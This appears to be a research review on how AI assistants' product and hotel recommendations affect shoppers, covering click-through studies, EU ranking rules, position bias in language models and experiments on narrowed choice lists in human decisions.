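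Within a day of receiving an answer that named a specific product, people opened a product page at the named shop in about 4.7% of cases and the named product's page in 2.07%. In earlier weeks, the same people had visited that product's page at a rate of 0.02%.

Iannelli and Ai also looked only at the days when someone opened a product page at the named shop. On 44% of those days, the person viewed a product from their own answer. The products' popularity might explain this, so they also compared the pages with an answer someone else had received about the same shop and type of product, and the match fell to 1.5%. Data from February to June gave similar figures, 42% and 1.2%.

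The 44% counts only people who opened a product page at the shop, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of people follow an assistant's advice. Only about 2% of the answers led to a visit to the named product's page within a day. Some people may have asked out of curiosity, and others may have bought the product elsewhere or later.

Iannelli and Ai found no detectable difference in visits between answers that named one product and answers that named several. A longer list should increase visits if it makes a good match more likely, and reduce them if it puts people off, as it did on Alibaba. These effects may have cancelled out, or the study may have missed a small difference. People who received a single product may also have asked a narrower question. The result therefore gives little guidance on how many hotels to list.

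Answers that quoted a price were associated with 0.93 more visits per 100 answers. Visits to the named product also rose more after ChatGPT answers (2.2 per 100) than after Gemini answers (1.0). The audit found that ChatGPT states its preferences far more often, which might contribute to the gap. But the two assistants also have different users and name different products, and Iannelli and Ai did not test the effect of wording.

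After an assistant recommended a shop or a product, 89% of visits to the shop showed no sign that the person had used the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. People also looked around more on these visits, viewing two or more products in 31.4% of them, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. A traveller might similarly read an assistant's shortlist, search for one hotel by name and end up comparing it with others on a booking site, where a different company decides the order.

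The study is observational, so some people may already have had in mind the product they later viewed. Iannelli and Ai give some evidence against this. Only 8% of the matched products were ones the shopper had named earlier in the conversation, and leaving those out barely changed the result. They propose a firmer test, randomizing which of several suitable products an assistant names. They had no purchase data and did not disclose the number of volunteers. Both work for Scrunch AI, which sells services to help brands appear in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such answers affect shoppers.

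### European rules on ranking

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet these duties, including assessing and reducing the risks that its service and algorithms pose to users' well-being and fundamental rights.

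*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads and give approved outside researchers access to data. That access could make future audits easier. In the September audit, researchers had to collect answers by automating a web browser, and they couldn't confirm which model had written ChatGPT's answers.

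It is less clear whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, though the Commission has not yet decided. If it decides otherwise, the extra duties could apply to a list of hotels that ChatGPT finds by searching the web but not to one it produces without searching.

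One of the extra duties, set out in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires very large search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system they use. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If ChatGPT's shopping results count as a recommender system, the traveller might be able to ask for a shortlist that ignores everything ChatGPT has inferred from earlier conversations. Such a list would be easier to compare with other people's, but it would probably fit the traveller less well.

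Article 27 requires companies to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and any settings that let users change them. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a duty of online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 27 may not apply to it.

The Digital Markets Act, the law behind the EU's browser choice screens, has stricter rules on ranking, but they apply only to companies that the Commission has named as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper must not rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The Act defines ranking as the relative prominence given to goods or services (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining self-preferencing*). Under that definition, an assistant could favour a hotel by giving it a larger picture, without changing the order of the list.

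The Commission enforced this rule in July 2026, when it fined Google €460 million for treating its own services, including hotel and shopping results, better than rival services in Google Search. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google had placed its services at the top of the page or given them enhanced visuals and filters that rivals didn't get. Google also proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational search, and the Commission said talks on these would continue.

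Platforms can depart from independent advice in ways other than favouring their own services. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, list 15 objectives other than independent advice that can shape a platform's recommendations, such as selling sponsored places or keeping people engaged. They conclude that the Digital Markets Act limits how gatekeepers can design recommendations but does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

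The Act doesn't list generative AI among the services it regulates, but it does cover search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think that ChatGPT could become a gatekeeper service if OpenAI meets the Act's thresholds. Unless that happens, the ban on self-preferencing would not stop OpenAI from launching a hotel-booking service and putting it at the top of every list.

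## Does the order in which a model reads options change what it recommends?

When an assistant searches for hotels, it often reads a list that another company has already ordered. A booking site might return forty hotels with its most profitable partners at the top, and the assistant's language model then picks five and reorders them. If the model has *input-order bias*, a tendency to favour options it reads early, the booking site's ranking influences the shortlist, even though the shortlist looks like the assistant's own advice.

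People's own position bias then affects what they choose from the assistant's list. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models the two steps separately. The AI's weights determine which products customers see, and the customers' own weights determine which of those they buy.

The form of the answer affects how much the model's order bias changes what travellers book. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well, and the model lists the one it read first at the top 70% of the time. If the assistant shows both hotels and travellers book the top one 60% of the time, the hotel the model read first gets 54% of the bookings (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is close to an even split. If the assistant names only its top hotel and travellers book it, the hotel the model read first gets 70%. A hotel left off a shortlist because the model read it late gets no bookings.

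### Eight products on a grid

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop, ACES, to measure what influences an AI shopper's choices. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. A model looked at a picture of the page and bought one product for a "typical person" with no particular requirements. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

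The experiment covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 scenarios in each. Every scenario shuffled the order of the products, as Expedia's experiment did with hotels, and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

To separate the effects of row, column, price and other factors, the researchers fitted a *logit model*, which scores each product by adding up a number for each factor. The chance that the AI picks a product is *e* raised to the power of that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products.

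If the eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Only position would affect the scores in this case. The top row adds 1.045 to the score compared with the bottom row, and the first column adds 1.122 compared with the last. The top-left product therefore has a weight of *e*^2.167, or about 8.7, while the bottom-right product has a weight of 1. The eight weights add up to about 23.4, so the top-left product's share is 8.7/23.4, or about 37%.

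The same calculation for all three models shows that they preferred different places.

| Model | Top row, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

The best position for a seller's product depends on which model is shopping, and it can change when that model is updated. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from slightly favoring the bottom row to clearly favoring the top one. The published coefficients imply that the top row's share of choices between identical products rose from 48% to 64%.

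Allouah and colleagues also told the models not to be influenced by a product's position. This made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it weakened Gemini's preference for the top row but didn't remove it. The bias also persisted when the models read a ranked list of product data with no pictures, which is closer to what an assistant receives from a booking site. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on that list, and Gemini favoured the third.

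The models were less likely to pick products labeled "Sponsored", but the label reduced a product's chances by less than a good position raised them. If GPT-4.1 would pick a product in the bottom row 10% of the time, adding the label lowers that to about 8%. Moving the labeled product to the top row raises it to about 20%. A hotel could therefore gain from paying for a high place on a booking site even if the assistant discounts advertising.

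### What is first place worth in money?

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influences in terms of price. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence of sales language to one. Then they raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. For GPT-4o, a claim that the product was a bestseller with over 10,000 buyers had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on $130 headphones.

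Each product came first in exactly half of the trials, so a model that ignored order would choose the first option 50% of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence gave it little basis for choosing. GPT-4o would produce about the same rates if it took the first option automatically in one in eight trials overall, and in three in ten when it had little basis for choosing, and ignored order in the rest. Most of the trials also included a price difference, which gave the model a good reason to choose one product over the other.

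The researchers then measured how large a price difference first place could offset, using two identical products with no sales language. At equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time. The table shows how much more the first product could cost before its share of the choices fell to half.

| Model | Price-equivalent of first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
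| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | over 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% |

On a €120 hotel room, being listed first would affect GPT-4o's choice as much as a €1.20 price difference, and GPT-4o mini's as much as a difference of almost €17. The price-equivalents over 80% mostly show that those two models barely respond to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro still chose the more expensive one 44% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by price-equivalents alone.

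For most of the models, being listed first decides nearly every choice between identical products, but a small price difference outweighs it. The researchers ran these trials in July 2026, mostly on older models. The GPT-4o, Llama and Nova models date from 2024. The two Claude models are newer, but neither was among the strongest available.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models can still strongly favour one position when the options are alike. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had models choose between two software tools, such as weather services, from their written descriptions. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano chose the first tool about 86% of the time. In a smaller exploratory test with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second tool, choosing the first only 21% of the time.

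The gap between how often GPT-5.4 nano chose the first tool and the second was 72 percentage points when their descriptions were identical and 47 when the descriptions were different but equally good. The gap fell to zero when only one of the tools covered the region or language the user needed.

Hotels usually differ in several ways, which leaves less room for order to matter. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several much older ones, a choice of five hotels in random order, with random ratings, prices and other features. Averaged over all twelve models, the first hotel got about 22% of the recommendations, when an even share would be 20%. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as lowering its price by $12 a night. By comparison, raising a hotel's guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased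 its chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points.

Most of the twelve models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. A rough calculation suggests that it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average advantage across all twelve models, and that the average for the other eleven is less than one point. The exact figures warrant some caution because, in a repeat test, every commercial model gave the same answer five times out of five at a setting that normally produces some variation.

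Each model also gave a reason for its choice, and position appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. A traveller who asks the assistant why it chose a hotel is therefore unlikely to learn that the hotel's position in the booking site's list affected the choice.

Order makes little difference to strong models when a question has a right answer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that moving the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Claims of popularity, such as "Sold 50k+ units", had a much larger effect in the paper's shopping tasks, lowering accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested.

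Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between positions A and D. This changed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, by 15.3 points and that of GPT-5.2 by 3.6 points. Step-by-step prompting reduced the variation for most models, and position barely affected models that write out long reasoning before answering. The results were less reassuring in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting, so testing a model in English may not show how much order affects its answers in another language.

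The researchers also gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, a test closer to searching the web. Most models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end, but GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points depending on its position.

Reasoning also seems to help in shopping, where there is no right answer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected AI shoppers' choices mainly when the models used little reasoning. But in an experiment with 21,600 simulated purchases, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, found that more reasoning made models more likely to follow other people's choices, although it also made them less likely to follow defaults.

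The most recent evidence is *Seeing Like a Shopper* (November 2026), which found that GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 both still favoured the first line of a text list. The better models probably show this input-order bias mainly in close decisions.

The order of options may affect people more than it affects models. In an experiment where people and models chose songs from randomly ordered lists, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of the models and more in the people. If that holds for hotels, a traveller who asks an assistant to read a booking site's list might be less affected by its order than one who reads it alone.

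In the shopping experiments, however, the model usually picks one option from a handful. Choosing five hotels from forty involves many more close decisions, especially over the last spot on the shortlist, so a bias that only decides near-ties could matter more. It would make little difference to the traveller, since the tied hotels are about equally good, but a hotel could lose most of its bookings.

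### How averaging can hide a bias

Researchers often control for order by testing every pair in both orders and averaging the results, but the average can be misleading. Suppose a model compares two equally good hotels, the Adler at €100 and the Zentral at €130, and always picks whichever it reads first. On average it picks each hotel half the time, as if it had compared them and judged them equally good choices, even though it ignored a €30 difference in price.

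The results have to be split by order to tell these cases apart.

| What the model does | Picks the Adler when it's first | Picks the Adler when it's second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first hotel | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the Adler but leans towards the first | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Always takes the cheaper hotel | 100% | 100% | 100% |

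In the price-equivalent audit, Llama 3.1 8B took the first option in about 97% of trials, so its average was close to 50% for most of the sales sentences. Anyone who saw only the averages could have concluded that the model was resistant to sales language. Buecheler and colleagues excluded it from their comparisons between models.

Averaging is still useful when a model has a real preference, as in the third row of the table. The Adler's 65% shows that the model prefers it, but a single comparison with the Zentral listed first would probably have hidden this preference.

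### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the hotels once before the model reads them. This takes almost no extra work and stops a booking site from selling influence over the assistant through its ranking. But it only makes the bias random, so each traveller's shortlist still depends partly on the shuffle. The model also loses any useful information in the original order, such as which hotels guests tend to like.

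A more thorough method is to have the model read the list several times in different orders and average the rankings. With five hotels, five readings are enough to put each hotel in each position in the list once. Averaging also reduces the chance variation between an assistant's answers to the same request.

The assistant can instead compare hotels two at a time, in both orders, and count a win only if the same hotel wins both times. If the winner changes with the order, the assistant can treat the two hotels as tied. This method takes many comparisons, since forty hotels form 780 pairs.

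If the model scores each hotel separately, it never reads a list, so no hotel comes first. But it also can't compare the hotels directly, and it may give a dozen of them eight out of ten. The program then has to break the ties. Many standard sorting methods leave tied items in their original order, which would put those hotels back in the booking site's order.

The table shows how many hotel descriptions the model has to read under each method, which is a rough guide to the cost.

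| Method | 5 hotels | 40 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list once, shuffled or not | 5 | 40 |
| Read the list once for each place, so every hotel takes every place | 25 | 1,600 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 40 | 3,120 |
| Score each hotel separately | 5 | 40 |

An assistant could combine the methods by scoring all forty hotels separately and then comparing each pair of the best ten in both orders. The model would read 220 descriptions in total. The assistant could run the comparisons in parallel so the traveller wouldn't wait much longer, but the company would still pay for the computing.

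Other remedies change the model or correct its output. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) lists calibration and extra training among the existing approaches. Calibration means measuring how much the model favours each place and subtracting that from its scores. It takes little computation, but an update to the model can make the correction wrong. Gemini's preview version favoured the bottom row and the new version favoured the top one, so a correction made for the preview would have added to the new bias. Extra training can make a model less sensitive to order, but only a company that can retrain the model can use it.

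Asking the model to reason more is easier, but it takes more computing time, and Li and colleagues point out that it may be too slow for an assistant that has to answer immediately.

The way options are described also affects how much their order influences the model. Wang tested cases where only one of two tools could do the job but the other was described in sales language. Replacing the prose with a separate field for each capability, and leaving out the sales language, cut GPT-5.4 nano's order gap from 71 points to 20. For hotels, this would mean giving the model each one's price, distance and noise rating in the same format, without the hotel's own promotional description. The model would then have facts to compare as well as the order, provided that noise measurements are available.

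## Do people decide better when an AI narrows their options?

Several experiments have tested whether people decide better when an AI narrows their options. They used questions with right answers, so researchers could count how often people chose correctly.

A shorter list is more likely to leave out the right answer, but people may find it easier to pick the right answer if the list includes it.

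### How a prediction set gets its length

A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers, sized by a statistical rule so that it contains the right one with a stated frequency. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that gives each candidate a probability.

Suppose the traveller has a photo of a hotel that a friend liked and asks an assistant which of the forty hotels it shows. The assistant's model gives each hotel a probability. These probabilities may be too confident, so the assistant's developers first check the model on nine old photos whose hotels they know.

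Each old photo's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct hotel. A high score means the model did badly. Suppose the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95.

The developers want 80% of the lists to contain the right hotel. If the traveller's photo is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its correct hotel is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth old score, 0.80. The assistant therefore lists every hotel that scores 0.80 or less, meaning every hotel with a probability of at least 0.20. For a target of 90%, the developers would use the ninth score, 0.95, and the assistant would list every hotel with a probability of at least 0.05.

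| Photo | Highest probabilities | List at 80% | List at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90, 0.06 | 1 hotel | 2 hotels |
| Blurred | 0.35, 0.30, 0.22, 0.08 | 3 hotels | 4 hotels |

The blurred photo gets a longer list because the model spreads its probability over more hotels. The traveller can therefore get some idea of how sure the model is from the length of the list, which wouldn't be possible if the list always had three hotels.

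The 80% is an average over all photos, so the lists may contain the right hotel almost every time for clear photos and much less often for blurred ones. The guarantee also holds only if new photos are like the ones the developers tested the model on. If they tested it only on daylight photos, the guarantee does not cover a photo taken at night.

### Longer lists for harder cases

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such lists help people more than lists of a fixed length. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. The photo task had 20 possible answers and the other two had 10.

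For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers every time, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was. People could choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

| Task | Average length of prediction set | Top-three lists with the right answer | Prediction sets with the right answer |
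|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.3% | 98.2% |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The fixed lists contained the right answer slightly more often, so the advantage of prediction sets must have come from how people used the options.

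Much of the gain in accuracy came from lists with only one answer, where people were most accurate. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with lists averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had a single answer. The experiment can't show whether short lists helped only because they left fewer wrong answers to consider, or whether people also took long lists as a warning to think harder.

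The lists didn't consistently save time. People were clearly faster with prediction sets in the name task, but the differences in the other two tasks were small enough to be due to chance. In the emotion task, people without help were the fastest on average. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time people save by considering fewer answers.

The lists also didn't always make people more accurate than the model. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and people would have done better by always accepting it. The model was also more accurate than people in the name task, but less accurate in the object task. For objects the model often got wrong, such as buckets and batteries, people tended to do worse with the lists than without them.

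### Forbidding answers outside the list

If people sometimes reject a list that contains the right answer, a designer might consider requiring them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 attempts to identify what was in distorted pictures. There were 16 possible answers, such as a bear, a bicycle or an oven.

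In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them give an answer outside the set. People were more accurate under the strict version at every setting that made the prediction sets reasonably useful. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8%.

Restricting people to an AI's list helps only if the list nearly always contains the right answer. Suppose that when it does, people restricted to the list choose correctly 90% of the time, while people who can also give other answers do so only 85% of the time, because some of them reject the right option. Suppose also that when the list lacks the right answer, the second group still finds it 40% of the time. The restriction then helps only if the list contains the right answer more than about 89% of the time.

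If 95% of the lists contain the right answer, the strict rule gives 85.5% accuracy and the lenient rule about 82.8%. If only 80% of the lists contain it, the strict rule gives 72% and the lenient rule 76%. With these numbers, the two rules are equally accurate when about 89% of the lists contain the right answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer a similar explanation for their result. Under the lenient version, people seldom found the right answer when the list lacked it, and more often answered wrongly even though the right answer was on the list. This comparison is only suggestive, because the errors include cases where people chose a wrong item from the list.

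The researchers also looked for the setting that made people most accurate under the strict rule. To reduce testing, they assumed that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contained it. Finding the answer then also counts as a success on those shorter lists, and missing it on a short list also counts as a miss on longer ones. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because seeing a picture once could affect a person's second answer. But on average, people identified the harder pictures more accurately from shorter lists that contained the answer.

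The best list sometimes leaves out the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three candidates whose probabilities of being correct are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In hotel terms, suppose the most likely hotel looks like both of the others, but people never confuse those two with each other. People are right 49% of the time if the list shows all three hotels, 40% if it shows only the most likely one, and 60% if it shows only the other two, because they always pick the right hotel when it is one of those two.

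This list gives the highest accuracy, but it guarantees a wrong answer in the 40% of cases where the missing hotel is the right one. It would also be hard to justify to a traveller who asked why it left out the model's best guess. To build such lists, the designer must know which answers people confuse, and finding the best list can take far too long when there are many candidates.

### Left with one option

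A list can be so short that the person has nothing left to decide. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects people's performance and their *perceived autonomy*, meaning how free they said they felt when deciding.

The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, they watched a 40-second video from the drone, with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Ten seconds before the end, a sound signalled trouble, such as a failing propeller or trees ahead. The video then disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to pick one, and then learned whether the drone had crashed.

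One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one. The wrong actions that stayed available were the ones people had picked most often in an earlier study, so even the group with two actions had a tempting wrong option.

People with one selectable action saved the drone more often than any other group, and almost never failed. They also decided faster, and found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did. Accuracy seemed to fall as the number of actions rose from two to six, but the differences between those three groups weren't statistically significant overall.

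Participants rated their autonomy on a seven-point scale after four of the rounds. The averages below follow from the study's regression results.

| Selectable actions | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

The gap between one action and six roughly doubled, from 0.45 points after the first round to 0.95 after the fifth, and then stayed at about that level. Two actions closed the whole gap in round five and nearly three-quarters of it in round nine. In round ten they closed only about half, but that round was unusual because no action could save the drone.

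People with one action also came to find the work less meaningful. Their average rating fell from 4.96 to 4.53 over the ten rounds, while the average for people with six actions rose slightly, from 5.27 to 5.38. There was no clear effect on motivation, but participants had used the system for only about ten minutes.

The accuracy result depends on the AI never removing the right action. In the nine rounds that counted towards the score, the action that saved the drone was always among the options. Someone with one option could save the drone by clicking it in time, without understanding the readings.

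A person given only one option can't do better than the AI that chose it. If the AI's recommended action were right 70% of the time, people in that group would lose at least 30% of the drones, however well they read the instruments. Suppose that letting people choose between two actions raised the chance of including the right one to 85%. They would then do better with two actions than with one if they picked the right action more than about 82% of the time when it was available.

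Among people who had more than one action to choose from, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, with accuracy about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the autonomy scale. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because people rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control.

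Faas and colleagues point out that if a second option is enough to make people feel free, a designer could offer a *pseudo-choice*, in which the alternative makes little practical difference. A traveller shown one good hotel and one that nobody would book may feel freer than a traveller shown only the good one, but is no better off.

### A second suggestion and a panel of advisers

An AI can also name a second option without removing any of the others. The hope is that this will reduce *over-reliance*, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which a second suggestion or a second opinion reduced over-reliance in some situations, but its own experiment didn't show this reduction.

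In one study, 628 participants tried to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. A simulated AI recommended the right exercise about 71% of the time. Some participants saw only its recommendation and the reasons for it. Others saw the recommendation next to an exercise that "many people" would choose, with an explanation of why the AI's choice was better.

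When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. The researchers think this is because their design always paired a wrong exercise with an even worse alternative, which made the AI's mistake look good by comparison. A poor hotel recommendation would likewise look better next to a hotel that is noisier and more expensive.

The second suggestion had other benefits. People who saw it felt more autonomous than those who saw only the AI's pick, and about as autonomous as people with no AI. They also learned more. In a later test without help, they got 47% right, compared with 39% for people who had seen only the AI's pick and 32% for people who had never had an AI. As in the drone experiment, a second option made people feel more autonomous, but here it did not protect them from bad advice.

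Another approach is to ask several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with participants in Japan, who predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered on their own first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. The main comparison involved 260 of the study's 348 participants. Before seeing any advice, they were right about 64% of the time.

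Three advisers were better than one for predicting income, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating, where median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. They made no significant difference for reoffending, and five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task.

If the advisers had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But they were all simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. Five chatbots asked about the same hotel may also share mistakes if they all rely on the same reviews.

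How much the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers only groups of three in the income task, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right: participant switched to its answer | 90% | 46% |
| Majority wrong: participant kept the right answer | 21% | 60% |

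A single dissenter made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but also much worse at following a right one. Overall, people in these cases were more accurate when the advisers were unanimous (57%) than when one dissented (51%). The other two tasks showed the same trade-off, with no significant difference in accuracy. A dissenting view therefore reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't necessarily improve the decision. With five advisers, people still benefited from the advice when one dissented, but when the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task.

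This kind of narrowing differs from a shortlist because participants always chose between the same two answers. Adding advisers only gave them more opinions to weigh.

### Advice that is often wrong

In many of these experiments, the AI was right most of the time, but Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied an AI that was often wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions, but they were less reliable in some kinds of complex cases.

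In the study, 228 critical-care physicians in the United States each received four to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. A panel of five specialists had already rated every treatment, and the highest-rated ones counted as optimal. Each physician saw one form of AI advice and handled one case without any. They could always choose a treatment the AI hadn't mentioned.

| Form of advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
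|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Sivaraman and colleagues found that a single recommendation had the best result. It was significantly better than a list of options to avoid, but its advantages over two or three options and over no advice were small enough to be due to chance. The team had expected several options to protect physicians from poor advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them.

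Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. Whether the advice was good or poor, they chose the exact treatment recommended more often than physicians without advice did, 26.8% of the time compared with 8.0%. But when the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the recommended amount of fluid and changing the drugs. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

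When the AI gave two or three options, physicians mostly chose the listed treatments more often, whether or not the advice was good. Some found the options confusing, especially when they conflicted. The researchers suggest that one simple recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient, while several options make them work out what the AI means. They recommend showing the most direct advice first and letting people ask for alternatives.

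A longer list can make up for an AI's uncertainty only if the extra options are likely to include a good one. The prediction sets that helped people contained the right answer more than 90% of the time and often had only one item. In the sepsis cases, even the lists of two or three would usually have led physicians to a treatment that wasn't optimal, so the two findings don't conflict.

The specialists' ratings also stand in for patient outcomes. Several treatments may be defensible in a complex case, so which one is "optimal" is less certain than which object a photo shows.

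### From right answers to matters of taste

A prediction set is much harder to build when the traveller asks for a quiet hotel than when they ask for the name of a hotel in a photo, because the rule needs past cases with known answers. An assistant's developers could treat the hotel each past traveller booked as the right answer, but those bookings partly reflect which hotels the travellers saw and in what order. The list would then be good at predicting what people book, which isn't always what suits them.

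Showing more options when the assistant is less sure still makes sense, but the reason it is unsure matters. A regular visitor who types only eight words knows what they want, so a longer list probably helps. A traveller who doesn't yet know what they want leaves the assistant just as unsure, but is also more prone to choice overload. Asking that traveller about noise may help more than adding three hotels.

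People got more answers right when they had to choose from the list, but that isn't a reason to restrict a traveller to the hotels an assistant suggests. The traveller decides what suits them, so there are no right answers to count. A traveller who rejects all five hotels hasn't made a mistake, and the assistant can learn something about their taste from the rejection.

Narrowing the options probably affects perceived autonomy in the same direction when the question has no right answer, since people want some say either way. The size of the effect may differ, because the drone's supervisors couldn't select the greyed-out actions, while a traveller who sees one hotel can ask for others or search elsewhere.

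A traveller can over-rely on an assistant only for the factual part of the choice, such as whether a street is quiet, because a preference for a view can't be wrong in the same way. Agreement between advisers is also less informative about taste. Five chatbots that praise the Adler may be right that it is a good hotel, even if none of them has been told that this traveller sleeps with the window open.

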